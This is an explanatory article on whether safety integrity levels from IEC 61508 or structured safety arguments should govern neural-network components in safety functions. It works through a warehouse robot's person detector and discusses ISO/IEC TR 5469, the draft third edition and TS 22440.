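# Safety Integrity Levels or Safety Arguments: Deciding Which Safety Measures Are Enough for Learned AI Systems

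## How functional safety sets measures by risk level

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with protective systems, such as a light barrier that stops a press when a hand reaches in, or a controller that shuts off the fuel to an overheating boiler. These systems protect people only if they work when needed, so engineers must decide how dependable each one has to be and how to achieve that. Engineers usually base these decisions on IEC 61508, a seven-part standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that many industries have used as a model for their own standards. It sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) and assigns each level a failure limit and a set of development methods.

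Engineers devised this scheme for electronics and hand-written programs. It is poorly suited to components that learn their behaviour from data, especially neural networks. Some engineers want to extend the levels to cover these components. Others would ask the developer for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the measures taken are enough for the particular system.

### Hazards, risks and safety functions

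IEC 61508 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, repeats these definitions and the standard's definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Any safe machine therefore still carries some risk. How much risk people accept depends on the context and on what current engineering can achieve.

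Suppose a warehouse robot carries shelves along aisles where people also walk. The hazard is the robot's moving mass, the hazardous event is a collision, and the harm is a crushed foot or worse. People cross the robot's path ten times an hour. A camera films the aisle ahead, a neural network detects people in the images, and the robot must stop whenever someone is in its way.

Designers reduce risk in a fixed order of preference. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes the version that applies to machinery in Europe. Designers first make the machine inherently safer, for example by removing a sharp edge or fitting a weaker engine so that it cannot move fast enough to do serious harm. If a risk remains, they add technical protection, such as a light barrier that triggers a shutdown. Information for the user, such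 as a warning sign, comes last. Removing a hazard is preferred because the protection does not depend on a working sensor, and technical protection is preferred to a sign because it does not depend on anyone reading it. For the robot, a low top speed would be inherently safe design, the camera-triggered stop is technical protection, and floor markings are user information. A very slow robot would be safe but of little use, so the robot's safety depends heavily on the stop.

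The stop is a safety function because it brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. The British safety regulator, HSE, counts a control system as safety related if it significantly reduces the risk of a hazard and helps to bring the overall risk to a tolerable level, or if the equipment needs it to reach or keep a safe state. By that test, the network that detects people is safety related, but the software that plans an efficient route through the warehouse normally would not be.

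Engineers then consider the ways a function can fail. The obvious critical failure of a protective mechanism is doing nothing, but Adler and Klaes point out that a shutdown in the wrong situation can be critical too. It is a dangerous failure if the robot keeps driving towards a person. Braking for a shadow usually only causes a delay, though braking hard while carrying a tall load could tip the load over.

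### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Analysts start with the equipment and its ordinary controls, without any added protection. They list the hazards, estimate the risk of each and compare it with a criterion for tolerable risk. If designers lower a risk by changing the equipment, the analysis starts again, as *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a guide for engineers who protect particle accelerators, describes. Once designers decide to add an electrical, electronic or programmable protective system, the requirements of IEC 61508 apply to that system.

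Each hazard then yields a safety requirement with two components. The functional component states what must happen, for instance that the robot halts before it reaches a person. The integrity component, the SIL, states how dependably it must happen. Protection must also act within the "process safety time", which Brown (2000), writing at HSE, explains as the interval between an equipment failure and the hazardous event that follows if no safety function acts.

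Analysts choose the level by rating several risk parameters. IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022) uses the severity of the harm, people's exposure to the hazard, the probability that the hazardous event occurs, and the probability that someone can avoid or limit the harm. In the warehouse, analysts would ask how badly a collision could injure a person, how often people enter the aisle, how often the robot would hit them if it had no protective stop, and whether a pedestrian would have time to step aside.

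Part 5 of IEC 61508 offers several ways to turn such ratings into a SIL, and the choice depends on the sector and the circumstances (IEC, 2010). The contents page, as reproduced by the standards seller Accuris, lists a quantitative method, risk graphs, layer of protection analysis and a severity matrix. A risk graph is a decision tree in which each answer about a parameter selects a branch and the last branch gives the SIL. Layer of protection analysis counts the risk reduction from existing safeguards and assigns whatever reduction is still needed to the new function. Researchers used public money to develop a separate method for machine builders. HSE's *A methodology for the assignment of safety integrity levels* records that this method was accepted for an annex of the machinery standard IEC 62061.

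The quantitative method comes down to a division. Suppose that pressure in a chemical vessel would reach a dangerous height once in ten years, and that the operator can tolerate a rupture no more than once in 5,000 years. The protective shutdown may then fail on at most one demand in 500. That is a probability of 0.002, which lies in the band for SIL 2. Carrone gives the bands for all four levels:

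| Level | On demand: average probability of failure per demand | Continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

These limits are the target failure measures. The figures per demand apply to functions that have to act no more than once a year, and the hourly figures apply to those used more often or continuously.

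The two columns agree at one demand a year, because a year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10⁴. A SIL 2 function that fails on one demand in a hundred, with one demand a year, fails once in a hundred years. That is about once in a million hours, which is the hourly limit for SIL 2. When demands are more frequent, the same SIL allows a much lower probability of failure on each demand.

Suppose the risk assessment rates the robot's stop function SIL 2. With ten crossings an hour, the hourly column applies, so the function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A single robot would need about 114 years of continuous running to reach a million hours, and a fleet of a hundred would need about fourteen months. At ten crossings an hour, this limit allows fewer than one failure in ten million crossings, whereas a SIL 2 shutdown that acts once a year may fail almost once in a hundred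 times.

### Random and systematic failures

Adler and Klaes explain that, in practice, engineers working to these standards apply the target only to random hardware faults. As written, though, it reads like a limit on dangerous failures from any cause.

The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from "one or more of the possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware". For example, a solder joint might crack or a relay contact might wear through. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a manufacturer with records of thousands of relays can state how many fail per million hours.

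A systematic failure is deterministically linked to a certain cause. Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or a similar factor can remove it. Replacing the part with an identical one does not fix the problem, because the new part has the same defect.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996, which Carrone recounts, was a systematic failure. The rocket had two inertial reference units to measure its attitude and movements. They had identical hardware and software, and one was on standby in case the other broke down. Their software came from Ariane 4, a rocket with different requirements. Less than forty seconds into the flight sequence, the software tried to convert a number that had grown too large for the 16-bit format. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit followed one data cycle of 72 milliseconds later, for the same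 reason. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to their extreme position, which sent the rocket into a turn that tore it apart. The standby unit could have taken over if a component had burnt out in the active one, but it gave no protection against a software error that both units shared.

IEC 61508 classifies every software fault as systematic, because code does not wear out and a bug is there from the day someone writes it. The *Random Failure* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, quotes an ISO report that describes a bug as a pre-existing fault that causes a failure when input data activate it. Engineers disagree about whether a trained network's mistakes fit this description.

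The kind of proof a developer can offer depends on the classification. For hardware, engineers combine the known failure rates of components into a rate for the whole system, often with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures lead to a system failure. Carrone holds that these probabilistic methods are not valid for systematic faults, so they cannot give a failure rate for software.

Running the software and counting its failures would take too long. Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, calculates the test times from the standard statistical model. If software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester must run the software without failure until that chance drops to 5%, which takes 3/λ hours. For 99% confidence, it takes 4.6/λ hours. At 95% confidence,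 a limit of one failure per thousand hours requires 3,000 hours of failure-free testing, and the robot's SIL 2 limit of one per million hours requires three million hours, or about 342 years.

Ladkin accepts that software can have a failure rate but calculates that it is too low to measure in any practical test, while Carrone doubts that probability is the right tool for such faults at all. A developer who accepts either objection has no measured rate to show an assessor for software at SIL 2. The standard therefore regulates how people develop the software.

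### What a level demands of hardware and software

Designers show by calculation that random hardware failures stay within the target. Suppose the robot's camera has a dangerous failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, its computer 4 × 10⁻⁷ and its brake circuit 1 × 10⁻⁷. A failure in any of them disables the stop, so the rates add up to 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶. If the sum were too high, the designers could use the remedies Carrone lists: components that fail less often, more diagnostics, or redundancy. For example, if a self-test detects a dead camera and halts the robot, the failure interrupts the robot's work but is no longer dangerous.

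The corresponding grade for systematic failures is systematic capability, which runs from 1 to 4 and expresses how well an element's development guards against them. A SIL applies to a whole safety function, while systematic capability applies to an element that helps carry out that function, such as a software module. As a rule, a SIL 2 function needs elements with a systematic capability of at least 2. People confuse the two often enough that IEC (2026) lists a clearer distinction among the changes in the standard's third edition, on which voting closed in November.

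Part 3 of the standard covers software, and IEC (2010) describes its techniques as "graded against the required systematic capability". The grades are in tables, with a technique in each row and a level in each column. The techniques, which the Bureau of Indian Standards edition covers one by one, span all of development. They include formal methods for the specification, fault detection for the architecture, strongly typed programming languages, defensive programming, several kinds of testing, and impact analysis before anyone changes the finished code.

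The same kind of table governs who may assess the software. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), an industry group's guide for developers and assessors, reproduces these rows:

| Minimum independence of the assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | HR | HR1 | NR | NR |
| Independent department | – | HR2 | HR1 | NR |
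| Independent organisation | – | – | HR2 | HR |

HR means "highly recommended". NR means the standard advises against the option as insufficient, and a dash means it makes no recommendation either way. Where a column contains both HR1 and HR2, one of them applies, depending on the project. For the robot's SIL 2 stop function, the assessor might only need to be a person with no part in the work, or might have to come from a separate department. At SIL 4, the assessor must come from a separate organisation.

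ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, grades design techniques in the same way across four automotive levels, from ASIL A up to ASIL D. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces part of the standard's table on error handling. The table recommends static recovery, such as returning to an earlier sound state, at all four levels. It recommends graceful degradation at A and B and highly recommends it at C and D. In graceful degradation, the software prioritizes some functions so that a failure does less damage to safety. An ASIL D item also needs independent parallel redundancy, such as two dissimilar pieces of software doing the same job.

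It also matters how thoroughly a team applies a technique. An advisory annex to Part 3, which The 61508 Association quotes, has three grades of rigour:

- R1 involves few or no objective acceptance criteria, as when testers judge a program's behaviour from the outside.
- R2 involves objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as figures for how much of the code the tests covered.
- R3 involves systematic reasoning that the required property holds, such as a formal proof.

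The suggested minimum rigour is R1 at SIL 1 and SIL 2, R2 where available at SIL 3, and the highest available at SIL 4. On this informal scale, R1 could be enough for the conventional software in the robot's stop function. Moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 therefore changes the kind of evidence, as well as cutting the failure limit tenfold.

The tables leave some room for choice. A team that accepts less independence than the highly recommended minimum should record its reasons. For techniques, The 61508 Association allows alternatives that meet the spirit of the standard if the assessor finds them appropriate for the level. Adler and Klaes likewise note that different combinations of measures can satisfy the same SIL, and that this freedom is intentional. A project that follows the tables may therefore still have to argue for some of its choices.

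The grades also partly result from negotiation. For software at SIL 4, IEC 61508 recommends but does not require formal methods, which specify and check programs mathematically. According to *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020), major European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to make them mandatory at that level. Carrone says the processes assigned to each SIL result from value judgements about what would support a reasonable claim to have met it, and warns that even following them carefully does not necessarily achieve the level.

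### Learned components and assurance cases

A learned component, such as the robot's person detector, is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. The detector's developers collect camera images, mark the people in them and use them to train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Training changes those values step by step so that the network's answers agree with the marks more often. People choose the data and write the training program, but nobody writes the rule the finished network uses to tell a person from a pallet. Such a rule is also difficult to specify in advance. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition gives the example of a car that must detect every pedestrian on the road, where a specification would have to cover all the forms a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence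 in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, adds that an AI algorithm inherits the imperfections of its data. It describes a gap between the way developers build such components and the techniques in conventional safety standards, and expects developers to close the gap with alternative safety arguments.

An assurance case is a structured form of such an argument. Adler and Klaes follow the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which defines it as a reasoned, auditable artefact that supports a top-level claim about a system through systematic argumentation, evidence and explicit assumptions. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. The top-level claim for the robot might be that it is acceptably safe for its intended use in this warehouse, and the evidence would include the hardware calculation and the detector's test results. The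 developer has to write out the assumptions and the reasoning that leads from the measures to safety, both of which stay implicit in the standard when a SIL table is used. If the robot used an infrared camera, for example, the developer would have to state the assumption that a worker's body heat shows through their clothing, and the warehouse might then have to restrict what its staff wear.

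## The case for extending safety integrity levels to learned components

The argument for extending the levels to learned components is that none of the risk parameters from which analysts derive the SIL depends on the technology inside the protective system. A broken foot is equally severe whether the robot failed to detect the person in the aisle because of a loose wire, a programming error or a neural network's mistake. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 likewise states that a system needs the same level of functional safety with AI as without it. If the robot's stop function needs SIL 2 with a laser scanner, it also needs SIL 2 with a camera and a neural network.

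The person in the aisle is a good reason to hold the network to the same target as the scanner. But a SIL also selects the measures that developers take to reach the target. Sharing a target does not establish that the existing tables of measures, or any tables, will bring a network to it, so an engineer can accept the target while rejecting the tables. The remaining arguments for levels concern the tables and are mostly practical.

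### What levels do for suppliers, buyers and assessors

A robot maker rarely builds its own cameras and controllers. Safety integrity levels let it order a part with a systematic capability of 2 and a stated rate of dangerous hardware failures, and the supplier knows what to build without studying the warehouse where the robot will work. The supplier can also sell the same part to a crane maker. Outside bodies such as the TÜVs, the German inspection companies, often assess such parts, as the consultancy Gofore (2025) notes, so each buyer need not repeat the whole examination. A safety argument written for one warehouse is harder to reuse because much of it concerns that warehouse.

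Learned components weaken this advantage because their performance depends heavily on their environment. A detector trained on images from bright warehouses may do badly in a dim one, even though nothing in the detector has broken. Defenders of levels can answer that ordinary parts have limits too. A relay's data sheet gives the temperatures and currents for which its failure rate holds, and a detector's data sheet could give the lighting, camera height and kinds of clothing in its training images. The comparison is imperfect because a buyer can measure temperature, but nobody has a complete list of the properties of a warehouse that matter to a neural network.

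Tables help assessors by narrowing their task. If a table lists a technique as highly recommended at SIL 2, the assessor looks for the records of that technique, and a second assessor with the same file looks for the same records. Assessors still use some judgement, since they may accept alternatives, but they start from a common list. With a free-form argument, they first have to work out what the developer is claiming and whether anything is missing.

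Tables also help teams with little safety expertise. Michael Kindermann heads functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, a German maker of industrial sensors, and takes part in the international work on AI and functional safety. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Kindermann (2025) describes people who feed data into a system and "cheer if it showed nice behaviour". Kindermann would ask them about requirements management, configuration management and solid proof that the concept is valid. A team that has never written a safety argument can at least learn from a table that it must record which version of the network it tested. This benefit is modest, but it matters if the team would otherwise write a weak argument without knowing what a strong one looks like.

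Kindermann also explains why manufacturers want rules soon. If an engineer used AI in a safety function today and an accident followed, they would have to explain why they took the risk. At some point, an engineer may instead have to explain why they left out an AI system that would have prevented the accident. Either engineer could cite an accepted set of measures to justify their decision.

Peter Ladkin, whose calculation of test times appears above, objected to TR 5469 in draft. In *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, Ladkin (2022) recalled an earlier paper arguing that the report's drafters "had got the wrong end of the stick". He also cited work by a Cambridge group around the security researcher Ross Anderson, which produced networks that behave differently by changing only the order of the training data. This is a problem for attempts to secure a network's behaviour by prescribing how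 people develop it, because two teams could collect the same images, follow the same table and end up with detectors that miss different people. A defender of levels would reply that developers can record the order and, more importantly, test the finished network, but the case for levels would then depend much more on the tests and less on the development process.

### The 2010 edition and its "not recommended" entry

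Engineers often cite the current edition of IEC 61508, which dates from 2010, as advising against AI at SIL 2 and above. They are referring to Part 3's table of software architecture techniques, which lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4.

The entry covers only fault correction, which is narrower than its reputation suggests. In fault correction, software detects a fault in a running system and determines how to repair it or compensate for it. For example, a robot controller might detect a failing wheel sensor and use AI to select which other signals to use instead. The entry does not cover AI that carries out the safety function itself, as the robot's person detector does.

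The 2010 edition also doesn't help developers with such a detector. Its other tables assume a program that somebody specified and then wrote. In TR 5469, ISO and IEC acknowledge that mature functional safety standards do not deal with the use of AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. They also record that the entries on fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration (changing software while it runs) are under review for future editions. In the comment on dynamic reconfiguration, they distinguish a robot that keeps adjusting its own network on the job from regular updates that a company controls through its usual process.

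### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, and it presents its classification scheme as an example. The scheme classifies an AI technology by how directly it affects a safety function and how far known safety methods can cover the technology.

The answer to the question about effect is a usage level. Here are the six levels, with illustrations from the warehouse:

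| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system; automated decisions possible | The network that detects people and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system; no automated decisions | A network that reports a dirty camera lens as a diagnostic |
| B1 | Used only in development; the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool that generates code for the stop controller |
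| B2 | Used only in development; no automated decisions by the function | A tool that drafts code for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that sends the robot through busier aisles |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A stock forecast on a separate computer |

Level C covers software that a designer could easily overlook. Suppose a new route planner raises the number of people crossing the robot's path from ten an hour to twenty. The planner has no part in the stop, but the stop must now act twice as often. If the stop fails on the same share of demands as before, dangerous failures per hour double. Level A2 also needs care. TR 5469 warns that the evaluation of a diagnostic can change with its role, because safety may depend heavily on one diagnostic and hardly at all on another.

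A technology class answers the question about methods. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards. It can include a model that learned from data if people can check the result. Suppose the robot's designers run a hundred braking tests and have a program fit a simple formula that predicts stopping distance from speed and load. The formula has a few numbers, which an engineer can compare with the physics of braking.

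Class II covers AI that existing standards only partly address, but for which developers can identify additional methods that reduce risk by the necessary amount. Class III covers technology with no such known methods. One component can contain elements of different classes. For example, the C++ libraries that perform a neural network's arithmetic are ordinary software and belong in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

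The scheme combines the two answers as follows:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage levels A1 to C | Existing risk-reduction concepts | Existing concepts plus additional requirements suited to the usage level | No suitable set of properties and methods known |
| Usage level D | Existing risk-reduction concepts | Existing risk-reduction concepts | Existing risk-reduction concepts |

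At levels A1 to C, the AI may learn only during development. A network that keeps learning in the warehouse can be used only at level D, where isolation prevents its changes from affecting the safety function.

TR 5469 classifies components by technology class and usage level, not by SIL. A Class II network at usage level A1 falls into the same cell whether its function needs SIL 1 or SIL 4. For that cell, the developer must establish an appropriate set of requirements from existing concepts and from the literature that TR 5469 reviews. The scheme therefore sorts components by how much existing standards can help, but unlike the SIL tables, it does not specify measures for each degree of risk.

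### Classifying the robot's detector

One worked example in TR 5469 is a machine very like the warehouse robot. It carries materials around an industrial warehouse, and its designers have isolated its safety functions from the navigation and task software. Only the protective stop uses machine learning. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the distance to each point in view. Conventional software turns these distances into a three-dimensional picture, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, signals the motor to stop.

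ISO and IEC place the network at usage level A1 and in Class II. They leave the other components out of the analysis because those can be validated under existing standards. The person detector in this warehouse would also be A1, since its output triggers the stop without a human decision. Class II is plausible too, although the detector has a harder task than the network in the example. The network estimates distance, a physical quantity that a tester can check with a laser. Before testing the detector, somebody must decide what counts as a person in an image, including when someone is half hidden behind a pallet.

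TR 5469 points out that two existing sensor standards, IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998-1, break person detection down into functions that developers can trace, such as requiring a certain number of pixels or measurements to return a value within a given tolerance. Such a requirement applies to a laser scanner and a neural network alike, which supports the view that safety integrity levels and specifications need not depend on the technology.

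ISO and IEC put the network in Class II because developers can name methods for each property it should have. The example doesn't show whether those methods reduce the risk enough, which is what the robot's buyer wants to know. It raises the question of how many training images are sufficient but proposes no number, and it gives no tolerable rate of missed obstacles. A developer who reaches Class II therefore still has to show that using the methods is enough.

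### The three stages and the argument around them

For Class II components, TR 5469 describes a method that divides an AI system's work into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and processing new inputs to produce outputs. For the robot, these stages are collecting and labelling images, training the network, and detecting people in the aisle.

Developers first choose desirable properties for each stage. They then break each property into topics, find detailed methods for each topic and derive acceptance criteria from those methods. In the warehouse example, one property is robustness to input disturbances, which can come from ageing hardware or the surroundings. Robustness matters when the cameras acquire images and when the network processes them. Another property is the ability to cope when the place of use differs from the training environment.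 ISO and IEC assign this property to the training and output stages.

The example covers one property, verifiability, at the output stage. Developers define a correct output and the range of inputs they will evaluate. They measure performance at several scales, from single pixels to whole images to sequences of images, and trace the network's performance requirements back to those in existing sensor standards. They also vary several factors together to catch failures that occur only in combination. For example, a detector might handle dim light and crouching workers separately but miss a worker crouching in dim light. The developers set the criteria for ending verification in advance so that they cannot stop just because the results look good.

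In a companion example about a car, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in every image, pixel by pixel, and a third person marks a randomly chosen 10% of the images again. The developers use the disagreement among the three to measure how reliable the labels are. A supplier and an assessor could easily share a rule this concrete, and a table of methods by integrity level could include rules like it.

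ISO and IEC also embed the acceptance criteria in an overall acceptance argument, and they suggest an assurance case as one way to present it. The argument must show that the criteria agree with a general principle for accepting risk, such as ALARP or GAMAB. Under ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", developers reduce risk until the money and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. GAMAB, a French abbreviation, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as what it replaces. TR 5469 lists statistical evaluation and supervision of the network by other software among the controls that could support the argument. For Class II components, then, the report that goes furthest towards fitting learned components into IEC 61508 relies on the kind of argument that opponents of levels recommend.

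### Which techniques carry over to a neural network

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the technique tables of IEC 61508-3 row by row and comments on each technique's use with AI. A selection shows the pattern:

| Technique in IEC 61508-3 | Use with AI according to Annex A |
|---|---|
| Configuration management | Applies |
| Black-box, interface and stress testing | Applies |
| Fault tree analysis | Applies, and should also cover the handling of data |
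| Strongly typed language, coding standard | Applies to supporting libraries; very difficult for the model |
| Test coverage of statements and branches | Applies to the code, including the code that describes the model, but is less informative |
| Limit on module size | Needs a new measure, such as the number of nodes, connections or layers |
| Formal verification | Possible in part; hardly possible for the whole system |
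| Stateless design | Not appropriate |

Many techniques for conventional software also apply to learned components because they concern how the work is organized or treat the software as a closed box. Configuration management records which network, trained on which data, is running in which robot. A maximum cycle time may even be easier to guarantee with a neural network than with other software, because a typical network performs nearly the same calculation for every image.

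Other techniques carry over with changes. Fault detection in ordinary software might check that a value stays within its range. For a network, Annex A suggests checking whether incoming images have drifted from the training data or whether new kinds of object have appeared. Graceful degradation can mean responding to low confidence in the detector's output, for example by slowing the robot, but this doesn't help when the detector is wrong with high confidence.

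Redundancy also works differently for learned components. Developers can train several networks for the same task and let them vote, but Annex A calls for considering diversity in the training data as well as in the algorithms. Even two networks with different designs may both miss a wheelchair if their training data contained none, much as the two identical inertial units on Ariane 5 failed together.

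The rules about programming languages and style apply only to the code around the network. Strong typing stops a programmer from mistaking text for a number, and a coding standard limits risky constructions such as pointers. Both help make the libraries dependable, but the network's behaviour depends on millions of learned values, and coding rules provide no way to tell good values from bad ones. Annex A makes a similar distinction between development tools. Developers commonly train networks with TensorFlow, an off-the-shelf package that is difficult to certify, while TensorRT, which converts a trained network into a form that can run in the product, has a certificate.

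Test coverage is an example of a technique that can be applied to neural networks but reveals little about them. In a conventional program, testers check that their tests have run every statement and branch. If a branch runs only when the robot carries more than 500 kilograms, and no test uses such a load, the coverage figure shows that some code is untested. Deep neural networks typically have no such branching statements, so a single image of an empty aisle can run almost all the code and bring coverage close to 100%, even if the testers have never shown the network a person. Testers need to cover the possible inputs instead, which Annex A describes as difficult to achieve.

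Of the stronger techniques, formal verification carries over least well to learned components. According to Annex A, it should work for portions of the code but hardly for a whole AI application, because the executable code is too large. This matters little at SIL 1, where R1 rigour may be enough, but a great deal at SIL 4, where developers would look for a formal proof or similar reasoning. The techniques that carry over most easily are mainly forms of testing and record-keeping, so the existing tables are more useful for a learned component at SIL 1 than at SIL 4.

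Some of the comments are open to dispute. Annex A gives no reason for rejecting stateless design, in which software keeps no memory of earlier inputs, although a detector that judges each image separately seems to have this property. Annex A is more lenient on semi-formal methods, saying that nearly every machine learning paper already uses them by describing its network with block diagrams. These diagrams show how the layers connect but not what the network has learned, so a developer could tick that row without making the detector any safer.

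Annex A notes that it covers only Class I elements, which already fit existing standards, so its many favourable comments are not approval for a Class II detector. "Applicable" also means only that a team can carry out the technique, not that the technique finds the faults that matter. In equivalence-class testing, for example, testers divide the inputs into groups that the program treats alike and try one or two from each group. They can find these groups in the specification or code of a hand-written program, but they can't be as confident that a network treats all workers in yellow vests alike.

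### Levels designed for AI

Defenders of levels can write new tables if the old ones fit poorly. Annex C of TR 5469 gives a small example, adapted from an earlier publication, that sets three levels of requirement for work on data. At the low level, developers examine and record the major causes that could make the system less safe, and design their data accordingly. At the middle level, they also analyse risks across the whole system and document which features of the environment make the learning task difficult. At the high level, they also study earlier examinations, their own and other people's, and use an engineering method such as fault tree analysis to find further risks.

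For the robot, developers working at the low level might identify poor lighting as a major cause of missed people and collect images at night. At the middle level, they could also consider reflective floors and stacked pallets. At the high level, they would also consult the records of comparable robots. An assessor could check each step, and the demands clearly grow with each level. However, the steps describe only effort, with no target for how many missed people each level should prevent.

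In *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, Diemert and colleagues (2023) adjust the existing SIL for the difficulty of the AI's task, which they judge by how varied the inputs are and how open-ended the right output is. Combining this rating with the allocated SIL gives an "AI-SIL", which developers would use to select measures. The robot's detector would rate high for its inputs, since images of an aisle vary widely, but lower for its outputs, since it only reports whether a person is there. Software that chooses a path through a crowd would probably rate high on both.

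This proposal keeps the principle that required safety does not depend on technology. The stop function must still meet its SIL 2 target, and only the work needed to reach it increases. The proposal also corrects a weakness in the present tables, which assign the same techniques to a simple comparison of two sensor values as to recognizing people. Someone must still provide evidence that the measures selected for a given AI-SIL bring a network within the corresponding failure limit.

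### The third edition of IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TS 22440

IEC has meanwhile revised IEC 61508, and the British standards body BSI has put the draft scope of the third edition out for comment in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*. The draft uses the classes of TR 5469 under the name "software technology classes". It applies the standard to Class I algorithms and, in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, to Class II algorithms, but not to Class III algorithms. ISO and IEC are still writing that technical specification.

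According to a note in the draft, SILs can apply to the hardware that runs algorithms of any class. Engineers could therefore count the failure rate of the robot's computer, 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour in the earlier example, towards the SIL 2 limit even if the network on it belonged to Class III. This is sensible because a computer breaks down at the same rate whatever it calculates. However, buyers might wrongly assume that a SIL on a data sheet applies to the network. Another note partly addresses this risk. Under it, suppliers can apply the standard to part of a safety function, such as a camera module, but doing so does not give that part a final SIL.

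The draft scope of Part 3, which covers software, is less clear. The text on BSI's site applies the standard to Class I, then lists Classes II and III without a verb to show whether they are included or excluded. Whether they are included makes a large difference, because Part 3 contains the tables of software techniques.

IEC registered the final text of Part 3 for formal approval on 1 June 2026. Voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November, but IEC had not announced publication by early December. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027. IEC's summary of changes to Part 1 lists a clarification of the scope with regard to AI and refers readers to external guidance on the subject. The summary does not list the classes the final text covers, so the draft's division may have changed.

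For Part 3, IEC lists new requirements for offline support tools and regression testing. Offline support tools are software that helps develop a system but does not run in it, and regression testing checks that a change has not broken what worked before. Both could matter for learned components, because training software is an offline tool and retraining a network on images of wheelchairs can change how it responds to people who are not in wheelchairs.

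The additional requirements for Class II depend on TS 22440. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* explains that a joint working group is preparing the specification, with AI experts from one committee and functional safety experts from the committee responsible for IEC 61508. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements for developers to use with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance, and Part 3 examples of application.

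All three parts were unfinished in mid-2026. ISO and IEC had registered Parts 1 and 2 as projects in May 2024. The committee-draft stage of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, ended on 11 April 2026, when voting and comments closed. At the end of June, the safety consultancy Reynolds & Moore, one of whose engineers votes in the working group, was still presenting the specification from a draft and warned in its announcement, *ISO/IEC TS 22440* (2026), that the content might change. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, also lists the specification as a draft and highlights an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

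If the third edition appears early in 2027 and keeps the draft's division, a developer with a Class II detector may find that the standard depends on a specification that is not yet available. Until ISO and IEC finish that specification, the robot's developers have TR 5469, which helps them classify the detector and choose methods but sets no requirements that an assessor could hold them to.

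## The case for holding a model's errors to a numerical target

Tables of measures are meant to make a network safe by governing how people build it. An engineer who wants to keep safety integrity levels (SILs) could instead estimate how often the finished network is wrong and compare that rate with the SIL's failure limit. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) proposes this. Jens Braband works for Siemens Mobility, a train maker that needs approvals, and Hendrik Schäbe works for TÜV Rheinland, which assesses products.

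### The failure budget

Braband and Schäbe would derive the SIL in the usual way, whether or not the system contains a neural network. They argue that most machine learning is statistics. Training a network resembles fitting a line to points on a graph, but with far more parameters, and a fitted model has a probability of error.

Developers of ordinary software follow the methods for the required level and then treat the remaining faults as negligible. Braband and Schäbe do not think developers can do this with a learned model. They would count its errors toward the limit on dangerous random failures, which engineers otherwise apply only to hardware. Whether such errors are properly called random is disputed, but they can be counted the same way under another name.

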